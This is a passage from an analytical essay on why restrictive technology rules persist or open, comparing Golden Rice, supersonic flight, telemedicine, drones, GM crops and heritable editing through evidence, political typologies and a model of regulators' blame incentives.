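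In July 2021, Philippine regulators became the first in the world to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting. PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop it, lists earlier food-safety clearances from Australia and New Zealand, Canada, and the United States. Greenpeace, a farmers' group and other opponents went to court in October 2022. The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit on 17 April and also stopped the planting of a Bt eggplant. AFP's *Philippine court blocks GMO 'golden rice' production over safety fears* (2024) quotes the judges as citing "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties". They barred planting until the agencies submitted proof of safety and complied with all legal requirements.

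The judges relied on a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. No study can provide such certainty for any crop, so a regulator who waited for it would block nearly every crop, safe or harmful. The first ruling also stopped all new applications for GM products, including imports. The opponents themselves asked the court to reconsider that part, because Philippine livestock farmers depend on imported GM maize and soya. In August 2024 the court narrowed its order to the two crops, the Inquirer (2024) reported.

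PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Philippine farmers still grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares, and ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc for planting in April 2026.

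The evidence suggests that delaying Golden Rice led to deaths if the rice would have worked and people would have eaten it. No country has grown it long enough to test either condition. The 1.4 million figure is therefore a forecast that depends on both conditions, not a count of people harmed.

### Supersonic flight

Travellers lost little from the supersonic ban for most of the time it was in force, because no manufacturer had an economical aircraft ready. The ban more clearly prevented frequent sonic booms. A busy transcontinental route would have produced more booms a day than the Oklahoma City tests, and about a quarter of residents there found the booms unacceptable by the end of the tests.

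The ban may also have limited damage to the climate, although that was not its purpose. In 2018 the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, modelled a new supersonic airliner and found that it would probably burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. Some of the difference is due to seating. Business-class passengers on an ordinary jet take up more room, and compared with the fuel burned for each of them, the supersonic airliner would burn three times as much per passenger in the best case.

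By a rough calculation, an efficient jet burns about 100 kilograms of fuel per passenger over 4,000 kilometres. A supersonic jet burning five to seven times as much would use an extra 400 to 600 kilograms, producing about 1.3 to 1.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does about $190 of damage. Each passenger would therefore impose roughly $240 to $360 of damage on other people to save about two and a half hours, or around $100 to $145 per hour saved. Many of Concorde's passengers would have paid that without complaint, but most airline passengers would not. A fuel tax would leave the choice to the traveller, whereas a speed limit over land does not affect supersonic flights over the sea.

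How much a supersonic fleet would damage the ozone layer depends heavily on the aircraft's design. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides from a large fleet might cut the ozone layer by about half. Later models showed much smaller losses. In 2022 Sebastian Eastham and colleagues simulated two possible fleets. The first, flying at Mach 1.6 and burning 19 million tonnes of fuel a year, reduced global ozone by 0.046 per cent. The second flew higher, at Mach 2.2, and reduced ozone by nearly 0.8 per cent, 17 times as much, although it burned less fuel. For comparison, ozone outside the polar regions is still about 2 per cent below its level before industrial chemicals damaged it.

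In 1973, a cautious regulator had to weigh the proven nuisance of sonic booms and an alarming but unsettled estimate of ozone damage against a supersonic airliner that few airlines wanted. I don't think the evidence is strong enough to call the original ban a mistake. The case against keeping it is stronger for the years after 2016, when NASA published its measurements of boom-free flight, but even then the loss was small until a company had an aircraft that could use the technique.

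### Telemedicine

Telemedicine has better evidence than the other cases, because millions of Medicare patients used it after 2020. Carter Nakamoto, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues compared patients of the health systems that used telemedicine most with patients of those that used it least. By 2021 and 2022, relative to 2019, patients in the high-use group had:

- about 2 per cent more outpatient visits, counting remote and in-person ones together;
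- 14.4 fewer emergency visits a year per 1,000 people, a fall of 2.7 per cent;
- slightly better adherence to common diabetes and cholesterol drugs;
- $248 more spending per person per year, a rise of 1.6 per cent.

The extra spending came to about $17,000 per emergency department visit avoided, so these results do not support the idea that telemedicine pays for itself by preventing such visits. The spending also bought better access and adherence, so the service may still be worth having. However, health systems chose how much telemedicine to use and may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

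Randomised trials avoid that problem but cover narrower groups. Joseph Greer and colleagues assigned 1,250 patients with advanced lung cancer to receive palliative care by video or in person, and reported in 2024 that quality of life was equivalent in the two groups. This is good evidence that video works for care that consists mostly of conversation, but weak evidence that it works for a first appointment about unexplained stomach pain, when a doctor may need to examine the patient.

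Delays in offering addiction treatment by telehealth may have led to deaths. Christopher Jones and colleagues found in 2023 that among Medicare patients with opioid addiction, the odds of dying from an overdose were about a third lower for those who received telehealth for it than for those who didn't. Patients stable enough to keep a video appointment may have been at lower risk anyway, so the true effect could be smaller.

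The same relaxation of the rules made abuse easier. Done, a California company, sold subscriptions for treating attention disorders. Federal prosecutors said it had arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills and taken in over $100 million, partly by discouraging follow-up appointments and refilling prescriptions automatically. In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs and to commit health care fraud. When the two were arrested in June 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 patients might lose access to treatment, which some of them presumably needed.

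A compulsory first visit in person would have made Done's business much harder to run, but it would not have made the crime impossible. American "pill mills" sold opioid prescriptions from ordinary clinics for years. Fraud against Medicare seems to have been limited in the first year of wider telehealth coverage. Government inspectors reviewed about 742,000 clinicians who billed for telehealth and identified 1,714, or 0.2 per cent, whose billing looked high-risk. Medicare had paid those 1,714 about $128 million.

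The old payment rules seem to have been a mistake by the 2010s, when patients had suitable phones at home. The evidence on controlled drugs is more mixed, but it favours checks on prescribers over either a compulsory visit for everyone or no check at all.

### Drones

Small drones have caused many minor injuries. They caused an estimated 4,000 or so injuries in the United States between 2015 and 2020, based on a federal sample of hospital emergency departments. Most were cuts, often to the fingers. Collisions with crewed aircraft could be far worse. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. The Associated Press found that drones accounted for 122 of the 240 near misses that airliner pilots reported over a decade at the 30 busiest US airports. Pilots sometimes mistake a balloon or a bird for a drone, so the reports are a poor measure of danger, though a sharp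 rise would still be a warning.

Confirmed collisions are rarer. In 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another punched a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. Both aircraft landed safely. In each case the operator had flown the drone out of sight without permission, so the collisions show why detection equipment matters but are little evidence about companies that use it. Licensed companies have accidents too, as when two Amazon delivery drones struck a construction crane in Arizona in October 2025.

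Longer drone flights also allow faster medical deliveries. Researchers in Sweden sent drones carrying defibrillators to suspected cardiac arrests, and in two thirds of the cases they could compare, the drone arrived before the ambulance, typically by about three minutes. In Rwanda, drones delivered blood to hospitals more than an hour faster than road vehicles.

A record without deaths does not yet show that routine drone deliveries are safe enough. Even if Zipline's first million deliveries killed nobody, the true rate could be as high as about three deaths per million deliveries. American road traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, or roughly 0.06 per million five-mile delivery trips. Drone companies would need about 50 million deliveries without a death to show that they are as safe as cars. The FAA's slowness may therefore have done harm by delaying defibrillator deliveries,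 where the benefit is large, and power-line inspections, where few people are underneath. There is too little evidence to call it a mistake for parcel deliveries over suburbs.

### When is it worth waiting?

Waiting has value if a regulator may learn something and a wrong approval would be hard to undo. Wesseler and Zilberman tried to measure this value for Golden Rice. They estimated the crop's net benefit to India at $2.76 billion. They assumed that the government feared some permanent harm, would learn the truth after ten years on average, and had an even chance of finding the fear unfounded. With discounting, the option to wait was worth $1.07 billion. Waiting therefore made sense only if the government valued the feared harm at more than the difference, about $1.7 billion.

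Their formula subtracts all of the feared harm from the value of immediate approval, even though there is only an even chance that the harm is real. Correcting this by counting half the harm would double the threshold to about $3.4 billion, which strengthens their argument that India's caution was expensive. Both versions also leave out what a government could learn by allowing the crop in one district first. Including that would make a complete halt harder to justify.

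Both approving and delaying a technology can cause irreversible harm. Wesseler and Zilberman classed about 74 per cent of the health benefits of Golden Rice as irreversible, because they consist of preventing deaths, blindness and other permanent damage. A government that delays approval to avoid irreversible environmental harm may therefore be accepting permanent harm to children.

The cases differ in how far a mistake could be undone. Medicare can stop paying for a type of video consultation, and the FAA can ground a fleet of drones, but neither action can reverse an overdose or a fatal collision. If supersonic flights stopped, ozone would largely recover within years, but some of their carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries. GM seed is hard to recall once farmers save and trade it, as happened in Brazil. The case for waiting is much stronger for embryo editing than for telemedicine,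 because an error could pass to descendants, few couples need the technique, and its safety is unproven.

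## Did the technology or its industry predict the outcome?

The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. If governments had followed that principle, technologies that risk permanent harm would have stalled and the others would have adapted. Heritable editing, which stalled, and telemedicine, which adapted, fit this pattern. Supersonic flight doesn't, because ending the flights would end the sonic booms, yet the American ban has lasted 53 years. Some other feature of a technology or its industry may predict the outcome better.

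### Nine candidate predictors

For each feature below, a "yes" should make a workable regime more likely. Five concern the technology:

- *Bystanders spared*: ordinary use does little harm to people who did not choose it.
- *Easy to stop*: the authorities can end the use quickly, and the main harm ends with it.
- *Measurable harm*: officials can measure the main harm as it happens.
- *Small trials*: use can begin on a scale where a failure would hurt few people, and not badly.
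- *Cheap trials*: a small company or a university department could pay for one trial.

Four concern the industry:

- *Broad benefit*: many people would notice a gain for themselves.
- *Existing users*: many people already used the technology while the restrictive rule was in force.
- *Quiet incumbents*: no established business or profession fought hard against it.
- *Exit*: companies could take their business abroad, which should worry a government that wants to keep them.

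The table scores each technology under its restrictive rule, before any reform. A "yes" counts as a match if the technology opened, as does a "no" if it froze. A "partly" counts as half a match.

| Feature | Supersonic flight (froze) | GM crops in Europe (froze) | Heritable editing (froze) | Drones within sight (opened) | Telemedicine (opened) | Matches out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders spared | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 3.5 |
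| Easy to stop | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Measurable harm | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Small trials | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Cheap trials | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Broad benefit | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | 4.5 |
| Existing users | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | 4.5 |
| Quiet incumbents | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | 2.5 |
| Exit | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 1.5 |

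These totals are weak evidence. A feature unrelated to the outcome would match 2.5 of the five cases on average. If we filled in the table by tossing coins, we would expect one or two of the nine features to match at least four cases (9 × 6/32 ≈ 1.7), and in the actual table two do. Whoever fills in the table knows how each case ended, which could bias the answers. Some answers also depend on the date. A European official in 1998 did not have two decades of health data on GM food and might have answered "partly" on bystanders, which would raise that row to 4. Comparisons that hold the technology or the country fixed are stronger evidence.

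### Features of the technology

Supersonic flight is the clearest case of harm to bystanders, since most people under a busy route would hear the booms without ever flying on the planes. GM crops don't fit this pattern, because Europe blocked them even though researchers have found no substantiated evidence that they are worse for health than other crops.

Reversibility explains the outcome best for heritable editing and worst for supersonic flight, with GM crops in between. Romanian growers stopped growing GM soya in a single season when the law required it, but Brazilian growers had planted so much smuggled seed that their government allowed the crop.

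Agreeing on how much harm to accept matters more than measuring it. Engineers could measure a sonic boom precisely in 1964, but the FAA could not say how many annoyed residents were acceptable. European governments similarly could not decide how much harm to butterflies from maize pollen to accept. Heritable editing fits the prediction better, because a clinic can't sample enough of an embryo to find every fault, and some effects might take decades to appear.

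Drones are the best example of a technology that people could try on a small scale. A company photographing a roof risked little, and thousands of such flights gave the FAA experience it could use. Supersonic flight is harder to try out. A test over a desert can show whether the boom reaches the ground, but finding out whether people will put up with it requires flying over a town. Even the smallest clinical trial of heritable editing would involve the birth of a child with an edited genome.

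GM crops stalled in Europe even though they could be tested in small plots. Companies and universities ran many European field trials in the 1990s, and the European Food Safety Authority later had plenty of data to assess, but national governments still deadlocked over its advice. The cost of a trial doesn't predict the outcome for GM crops either, since a field plot is cheap. It is also an awkward measure for heritable editing, because the injection might cost a few thousand dollars but a proper trial would follow the children for life.

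The same GM crops spread in the Americas and stalled in Europe, so the plants' features cannot explain the difference. At most, those features made one outcome easier than the other.

### Features of the industry

Telemedicine best fits the idea that broad benefits help a technology adapt, because millions of patients could see what they gained from staying at home. Early GM foods offered shoppers very little, and the Council on Foreign Relations observed that a sizeable minority of consumers thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. But American shoppers gained no more than European ones, and American farmers planted the crops anyway. A broad benefit therefore wasn't necessary, so its high score in the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

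The score for existing users is partly circular, because a ban stops people from becoming users. Comparing cases with different numbers of users is more informative. European livestock farmers already relied on imported GM feed, and the European Commission kept approving imports while it left a cultivation application undecided. Congress kept renewing home consultations for millions of Medicare patients. Fewer people depended on the emergency licensing orders, and most states let them lapse. Romania is the counterexample. It had many GM soya growers, but they lost their crop because joining the EU meant accepting the EU's approvals.

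Telemedicine also shows that a technology can be permitted before it has many users. Most of its users came after the emergency permission, and they then made that permission hard to withdraw.

The strength of incumbents predicts little unless one knows whether they support or oppose the technology. Heritable editing best fits the pattern of a technology stalling when incumbents oppose it. In March 2015, months before Congress adopted its ban, Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company and chaired the industry's main alliance, joined colleagues in *Nature* in asking scientists to stop editing human embryos. They feared that a backlash would damage treatments for existing patients. Supersonic flight is an exception, because it stalled even though no powerful business had much to lose from it. In telemedicine, the incumbents changed sides once doctors could bill for video consultations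 themselves.

Companies' ability to move abroad was the worst predictor of all. Only supersonic flight fully fits the idea that governments adapt their rules when companies can leave, since manufacturers could not move American overland routes abroad and the ban lasted. Drones partly fit. Amazon tested delivery drones in Canada in 2015 while it complained about American rules, and the FAA published a general rule the next year, though for a different kind of flight. GM crops do not fit. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, and the EU took another 14 years to adopt lighter rules. A company that leaves also stops lobbying at home, so its departure may reduce the pressure on a government as easily as increase it. Telemedicine does not fit either, because companies could not take American patients abroad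 and their market still opened.

### Who gains and who pays

Scoring incumbents and benefits separately misses how they interact. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson combined them in a scheme that DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, sets out. Wilson asked whether the costs and the benefits of a policy each fall on a few people or on many. A few people with a lot at stake have good reason to organise, while many people with a little at stake usually don't bother. This gives four kinds of politics:

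- *client politics*, where a few gain and many each pay a little, so the few tend to get their way quietly;
- *entrepreneurial politics*, where many gain a little and a few pay a lot, so change usually needs a champion who can stir up the public;
- *interest-group politics*, where a few gain and a few others pay, so two organised sides bargain;
- *majoritarian politics*, where many gain and many pay, so general opinion matters most.

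The answer depends on the baseline for measuring gains and losses. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, objected that Wilson did not settle whether that baseline is the existing policy or no policy at all. In the case of supersonic flight, imposing the ban benefited many residents at the expense of a few manufacturers, which makes it entrepreneurial politics. Lifting the ban does the reverse, which looks like client politics. The next table classifies the decision to lift each restriction.

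| Restriction to lift | Main winners | Main losers, as they see it | Wilson's type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over land | A few manufacturers and travellers | Residents under the routes | Client | Ban still in force |
| Growing GM crops in Europe | Seed companies, some farmers | Shoppers | Client | Blocked |
| Heritable editing | A few couples and start-ups | The wider public | Client | Blocked |
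| Drones within sight | Film and survey businesses | People below | Client | Opened |
| Drones beyond sight | Delivery and inspection companies | Crop dusters, private pilots | Interest-group | Long bargaining |
| Medicare payment for home consultations | Patients | Taxpayers | Majoritarian | Opened, then renewed |

Three of the four client cases stayed closed, although client politics should favour opening. The scheme therefore predicts who wins poorly, but it is better at describing the conflict. According to Gustavsson, when both sides are organised, policy tends towards a charter of rights and duties that each side keeps trying to renegotiate. The FAA's proposed list of who gives way to whom closely fits that description.

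The failures have a common explanation, which is that one side was not well organised. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political analysis, replaces Wilson's question with the simpler one of whether each side has organised. For decades nobody organised against the supersonic ban because no manufacturer had an aircraft ready. Couples who can't have an unaffected child are few and scattered, which makes organising hard, and the companies that might speak for them are new.

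In Europe the opponents of GM crops organised first. A conference paper by Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, reported by Just Food, attributed the gap between European and American policy partly to timing and partly to the relative strength of industry and campaign groups. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, likewise treat GM regulation as the product of conflicting interests with unequal power. Gustavsson notes that the winners in client politics try to keep a low profile so that the losers do not organise. American seed companies benefited from a lack of organised opposition because they won their main decisions before the controversy began.

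Two further objections limit the scheme's use for a new technology. DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about the common situation in which nobody yet knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that politics helps decide this. The FAA can make drone companies pay for better sensors or private pilots pay for transmitters, and its choice determines who has reason to fight it.

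### Resistance to innovation

Wilson's losers are mostly people who expect to pay, but the Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma widened the category. His *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) covers nine controversies over nearly 600 years, from coffee and the printing press to margarine, recorded music and GM crops. In The Conversation's interview *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, identity, power or a view of the world, not simply because it is new or they are ignorant. He expected opposition to be fiercest when the benefits would go to a few people and the risks to many, or when the risks would come soon and the benefits late.

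Opponents often have several motives at once. A Harvard summary of Juma's book, *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016), lists vested interests, intellectual objections, psychological factors and intuitive reactions such as disgust. Opposition to margarine combined several of these. American dairy farmers had a commercial reason to oppose it, and their allies spread stories that it caused baldness and sterility. Technology Liberation Front (2016), a blog opposed to most technology regulation, cites Juma's finding that the dairy industry persuaded five states to require makers of imitation butter to dye it pink.

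Juma's account explains some objections that costs and benefits do not. Private pilots would lose money under the FAA's drone proposal, but many of their comments were about losing their priority in the air. Many opponents of heritable editing expect no personal loss and object to what it would mean to choose a descendant's genes. Juma also warned that scientific evidence can harden opposition if it does not address the loss people fear. The repeated deadlocks over maize 1507, despite favourable scientific opinions, are consistent with this.

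He emphasized perception more than the supersonic case justifies. Many Oklahoma City residents blamed the booms for damage that engineers could not find, which supports his view. But the booms were real, and residents could judge the noise better than any expert.

Resistance is also a poor predictor of a long stall. Coffee, margarine, refrigeration and recorded music all met fierce opposition but became ordinary. Because Juma chose technologies that caused controversy, his cases can show how resistance works and what opponents say, but not how much resistance it takes to stop a technology. His main remedy was to give more people a share of the benefits and a say in decisions. Technology Liberation Front complained that he left this vague and that it could give vested interests a veto. The complaint is partly fair, but the European experience suggests that people who are excluded can still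 find ways to block a technology.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Coffee eventually won, so a better test of whether value wins in the end needs technologies that did not. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for cases in which somebody seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology and held back because of harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger had researched:

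- geoengineering, here meaning the release of particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet;
- nuclear power, which some countries embraced and others abandoned or made too expensive to build;
- human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and which might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

Korzekwa puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, so a large benefit to society does not guarantee that a technology goes ahead. But he says the biggest reason to doubt the cases is uncertainty about who could have captured that value. With geoengineering, for example, most of the benefit would go to people who were not making the decision. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that cooling the planet would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year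 and be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain only about $10 billion a year beyond what its present climate policies achieve, and a coastal city would do as well or better by building sea walls.

The nuclear figures also depend on which fuel the reactors would replace. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that cheaper reactors would save the United States $16 billion a year, assuming they replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, and saved $20 per megawatt-hour. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, although fewer people would die from air pollution.

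Officials also have their own reasons to discount a large benefit. Korzekwa points out that regulators take the blame for a bad approval but get little credit for a good one. Wilson saw the same pattern in American agencies, where he was struck more by "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts" than by any appetite for power. In DeLong's example, a drug official fears approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, more than losing patients to a delay. In March 2020 this incentive reversed for telemedicine, because keeping patients in crowded waiting rooms would have produced visible victims.

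Korzekwa thinks social norms restrain companies most when regulations back them up. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked being fined and losing its standing in medicine. Scientists have most influence early on. Geoengineering research was taboo before 2006, and scientists published one or two papers a year on it. That year Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with an article in favour of research, and by 2009 the annual number had passed 50.

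Heritable editing fits this account well. Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost at once, and a court later jailed him. GM crops fit it badly, at least in Europe, where campaigners, supermarkets and governments had taken positions before scientific bodies broadly agreed on food safety, and the agreement did little to change those positions.

*Development without use.* Korzekwa's other main finding is that blocking a technology's use slows its improvement. Manufacturing usually gets cheaper with experience, with costs falling by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling, an industry that grows from 10 plants to 80 doubles three times and cuts its costs to about 51 per cent of their starting level (0.8³). An industry that stops at 20 plants only gets to 80 per cent, so the technology looks too expensive to be worth allowing.

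American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Stricter safety rules raised costs directly, so lost experience can't explain the whole increase. French costs also rose, though much more gradually, even while France was still building reactors. Geoengineering is a purer example of a self-sustaining block. Governments hesitate because nobody has shown that it is safe, and as of 2023 opponents had stopped both outdoor experiments researchers had attempted since 2010. This is the second case, after European GM crops, where being able to run a small trial did not lead to permission.

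Supersonic flight fits the finding best of the five technologies, with four American test authorisations in 53 years. Telemedicine fits it least, because phone makers improved cameras and connections for customers outside medicine, so the technology was ready when the rules changed. Embryo editing also kept improving under a clinical ban, because laboratories could study embryos without starting pregnancies and other researchers were developing the same tools for adult patients. Blocking a technology's use therefore slows its development most when nobody has another reason to fund the work.

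AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes how researchers brainstormed and asked around for promising examples of resistance, then studied those. This method can show that people sometimes leave a valuable technology alone and suggest how, but it can't show how often they do so or whether norms and cautious regulators are any less common where technologies went ahead. Korzekwa says he wrote with more confidence than he felt. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops and human genetic engineering as plausible further cases that the group had not investigated, so the study does not test two of the five technologies compared here.

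Nuclear power is the most informative of the three because countries with much the same technology had opposite outcomes, as they did with GM crops. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed its four plants after a 1987 referendum.

### Which predictors survive?

Whether a technology already has users is the best-supported predictor of the outcome, mainly because of the comparisons within Europe's GM rules and within American telemedicine. It is better at predicting whether a permission will last than whether it will be granted. Even when a technology has many users, a rule made elsewhere can still prevail, as happened in Romania.

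Small trials did not reliably predict whether a technology opened. Both technologies that opened had them, and heritable editing, which cannot have them, stayed closed. The FAA also used experience from limited drone flights to write wider rules. But GM crops and geoengineering stalled despite small trials, and three other features of the technology match the outcomes in the table at least as well. Small trials seem to make learning possible without ensuring that governments act on what is learned.

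The total size of the benefit does not predict the outcome. How widely the benefit is spread is a better predictor, but still a weak one, because the success of GM crops in America is a counterexample. The evidence here does not support the supposed advantage of exit, and knowing how strong incumbents are helps little in predicting the outcome unless we also know what they want. How well groups are organised is a more promising measure than any of these, but it is hard to score in advance because organised groups can change sides, as American doctors did over telemedicine.

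## Did the design of the rules predict the outcome?

American doctors went from opposing telemedicine to supporting it after Medicare began paying them for it, so rules can change an industry as well as respond to it. A rule's effect is easier to judge when nearly the same technology has faced different rules.

### Eight pairs of cases

The first five pairs below hold the technology roughly constant. The last three are narrower, and each compares two decisions made under the same law or after the same emergency.

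| Pair | More open | More restricted | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | United States | European Union | Mad cow disease, stronger campaigns, supermarkets that dropped GM food |
| Drones | Within sight | Beyond sight | More risk to crewed aircraft, organised opposition from pilots |
| Telemedicine | Medicare after March 2020 | Medicare before | An epidemic |
| Supersonic flight | Over the sea | Over US land | Nobody lives under an ocean route |
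| Embryos in Britain | Mitochondrial donation | Gene editing | Donation edits no DNA sequence |
| GM imports | Importing feed into Europe | Growing the crops there | Livestock farmers already relied on imports |
| Bt maize in Europe | MON810 | 1507 | MON810 won approval before the halt of 1998 |
| Licences | Medicare payment for home consultations after the emergency | Permission to treat patients in other states | Congress decided on payment, each state on licences |

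None of these pairs is a controlled experiment. The FAA treated the sea differently because nobody lives there, which makes the supersonic pair the weakest. The embryo pair is more informative, since both procedures came under the same British statute and regulator. The American budget rider blocks both procedures, so the technical difference between them can't be the whole reason Britain allowed one.

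### Proxies and harms

The United States limits the speed of planes over land as a proxy for limiting sonic booms. *FAA Wants To Legalize Supersonic Flight If Sonic Booms Stay Quiet Enough* (Werner, 2026) describes the FAA's latest proposal as a plan to regulate the strength of the boom instead of the speed of the plane. The agency has had a rule of this kind for offshore flights since 1978 but did not adopt one for flights over land.

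Rules that opened a market also relied on proxies for risk. The FAA limits small drones by weight, height and distance from the pilot, although none of these directly measures the chance of an accident. For GM crops, USDA asked whether the developer had used DNA from a plant pest. That is a poor guide to how the finished crop behaves, but American farmers still planted GM seed.

The outcome seems to depend on whether applicants can get the proxy waived by showing that they avoid the harm. A drone operator who can show that a flight is safe may ask the FAA to waive most of the limits. An airline with a boom-free supersonic aircraft had no equivalent option, because the supersonic waiver covered only tests. A proxy that can't be waived also weakens the incentive to design out the harm, since a quieter supersonic aircraft is as unlawful as a loud one.

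### What happens if nobody decides

In nearly every pair, both technologies were closed by default unless somebody acted to open them, so the default can't explain why one opened and the other didn't.

Bt maize in Europe is the exception. The European Commission has never made a final decision on renewing MON810 or authorising 1507, so farmers may grow MON810 but not 1507.

A closed default gives way when enough people want the product, as with GM feed imports and Medicare's cover for home consultations.

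### Exemptions

The FAA has granted exemptions for both drones and supersonic aircraft, but only the drone exemptions covered ordinary paid work. This led to working drone businesses that wanted a permanent rule and whose record the FAA could study.

Britain's mitochondrial exception also covers the technology's main use, one patient at a time. The 2020 emergency waiver covered telemedicine's main use on a far larger scale. In both cases, the legislature had already given someone the power to grant the exception.

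However, exemptions do not always lead to a general rule. Drone companies have waited a long time for one covering flights beyond visual line of sight. Waivers may even delay such a rule, because the companies best able to lobby for the rule often already have permission to fly.

### Sunset clauses

Reformers often propose expiry dates to make legislators look at the evidence again. Congress has provided a rough test of this idea by repeatedly renewing two rules that would otherwise lapse, one that allows a technology and one that blocks another. It has extended its permission for home telemedicine six times since 2022, and it has put its ban on regulators considering embryo editing in every annual budget since the one for 2016.

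In both cases Congress kept the existing rule. Ending the telemedicine permission would have angered millions of patients, and opponents of the embryo ban would have faced criticism over designer babies if they had ended it. MON810 is a third example of the existing arrangement continuing, since its expiry date passed without a decision.

An expiry date forces a vote, but nobody has to collect or read any evidence first. Both telemedicine lapses came from budget disputes. A temporary permission at least lets experience build up while it lasts, whereas a temporary ban produces no clinical experience, so legislators face the same question each year with little new evidence.

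### Deadlines

The DEA finished its special registration for telemedicine prescribers seven years late, and the FAA has missed deadlines on long-distance drone flights and supersonic aircraft.

Neither agency faced any obvious consequences for the delay. The older rules stayed in effect, and the burden of waiting fell on clinicians and companies. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, argues that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines for new rules.

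Lawsuits can help enforce deadlines. In *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013), McGarity told a US Senate subcommittee that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rarely finished its five-yearly reviews of air quality standards without being sued. But winning in court may not be enough. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on maize 1507, and farmers still can't plant it.

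Deadlines work better when the law also states what follows if the regulator misses them. An ordinary drug trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, so an official who has doubts must raise them within that period to keep the trial from starting.

### Why an official might refuse a good product

Suppose a new product has a 99 per cent chance of bringing $100 million in benefits and a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm. Its expected value to the public, in millions of dollars, is

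0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89

so the public should want it. Now suppose the official who decides gets no credit if the product succeeds and 100 points of blame if it does harm. For that official, approval is worth

0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 100 = −1

and refusal is worth zero. The official refuses. The answer would be the same if the benefit were $100 billion, because the benefit never enters the official's calculation.

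More evidence doesn't help much either. If further trials cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, approval is worth −0.1 points to the official, which is still worse than refusing. Even if the official were certain that the product was harmless, they would only be indifferent between approving and refusing it. A rule can therefore stay the same as the evidence improves, even when everyone involved understands it.

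AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that no one holds regulators accountable for refusing something good. It leaves open whether anyone designed the system that way. The asymmetry may instead come from politics, where placing blame is more rewarding than giving credit.

In the example, the official would approve instead if refusal brought just two points of blame, since an expected loss of one point is better than a certain loss of two. People who already use a product can blame the official for refusing, because they know what they would lose. This may be why existing users matter so much, and why a telemedicine permission meant for an emergency has been so hard to end.

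Real officials are less one-sided than those in the model. The FDA does approve new drugs, and companies, patients and legislators press it to do so. The model fits best where nobody with influence is asking for approval, as with supersonic flight for most of the years after 1973. It also fits some elected politicians, such as the European ministers who abstained on GM crops and left the Commission to take the blame.

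### Are American rules too costly to revise?

Blame can make officials unwilling to change a rule, and procedure can make the change laborious. To write or amend a regulation, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and explain its final decision well enough to survive in court. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that Congress, presidents and judges had added so many requirements to this once simple process that agencies were looking for ways to avoid it. Scholars call this *ossification*, a term the lawyer Donald Elliott borrowed from medicine.

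McGarity attributes much of the burden to the courts. Since the 1970s, judges have taken what they call a "hard look" at an agency's reasoning. A company that dislikes a rule can hire consultants to attack every technical detail, and the agency has to answer each attack in case a court sends the whole rule back. In his 2013 testimony, McGarity said that an agency that has put a rule through this process once has "every incentive to leave well enough alone". It also has less reason to experiment, because undoing a failed experiment would mean going through the process again.

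The claim was popular before anyone had tested it properly. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, accepted much of it in a 1993 recommendation. For *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) later collected every proposed rule they could find from the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years that followed. The department's work includes managing federal land and protecting endangered species, and its main agencies existed throughout the period.

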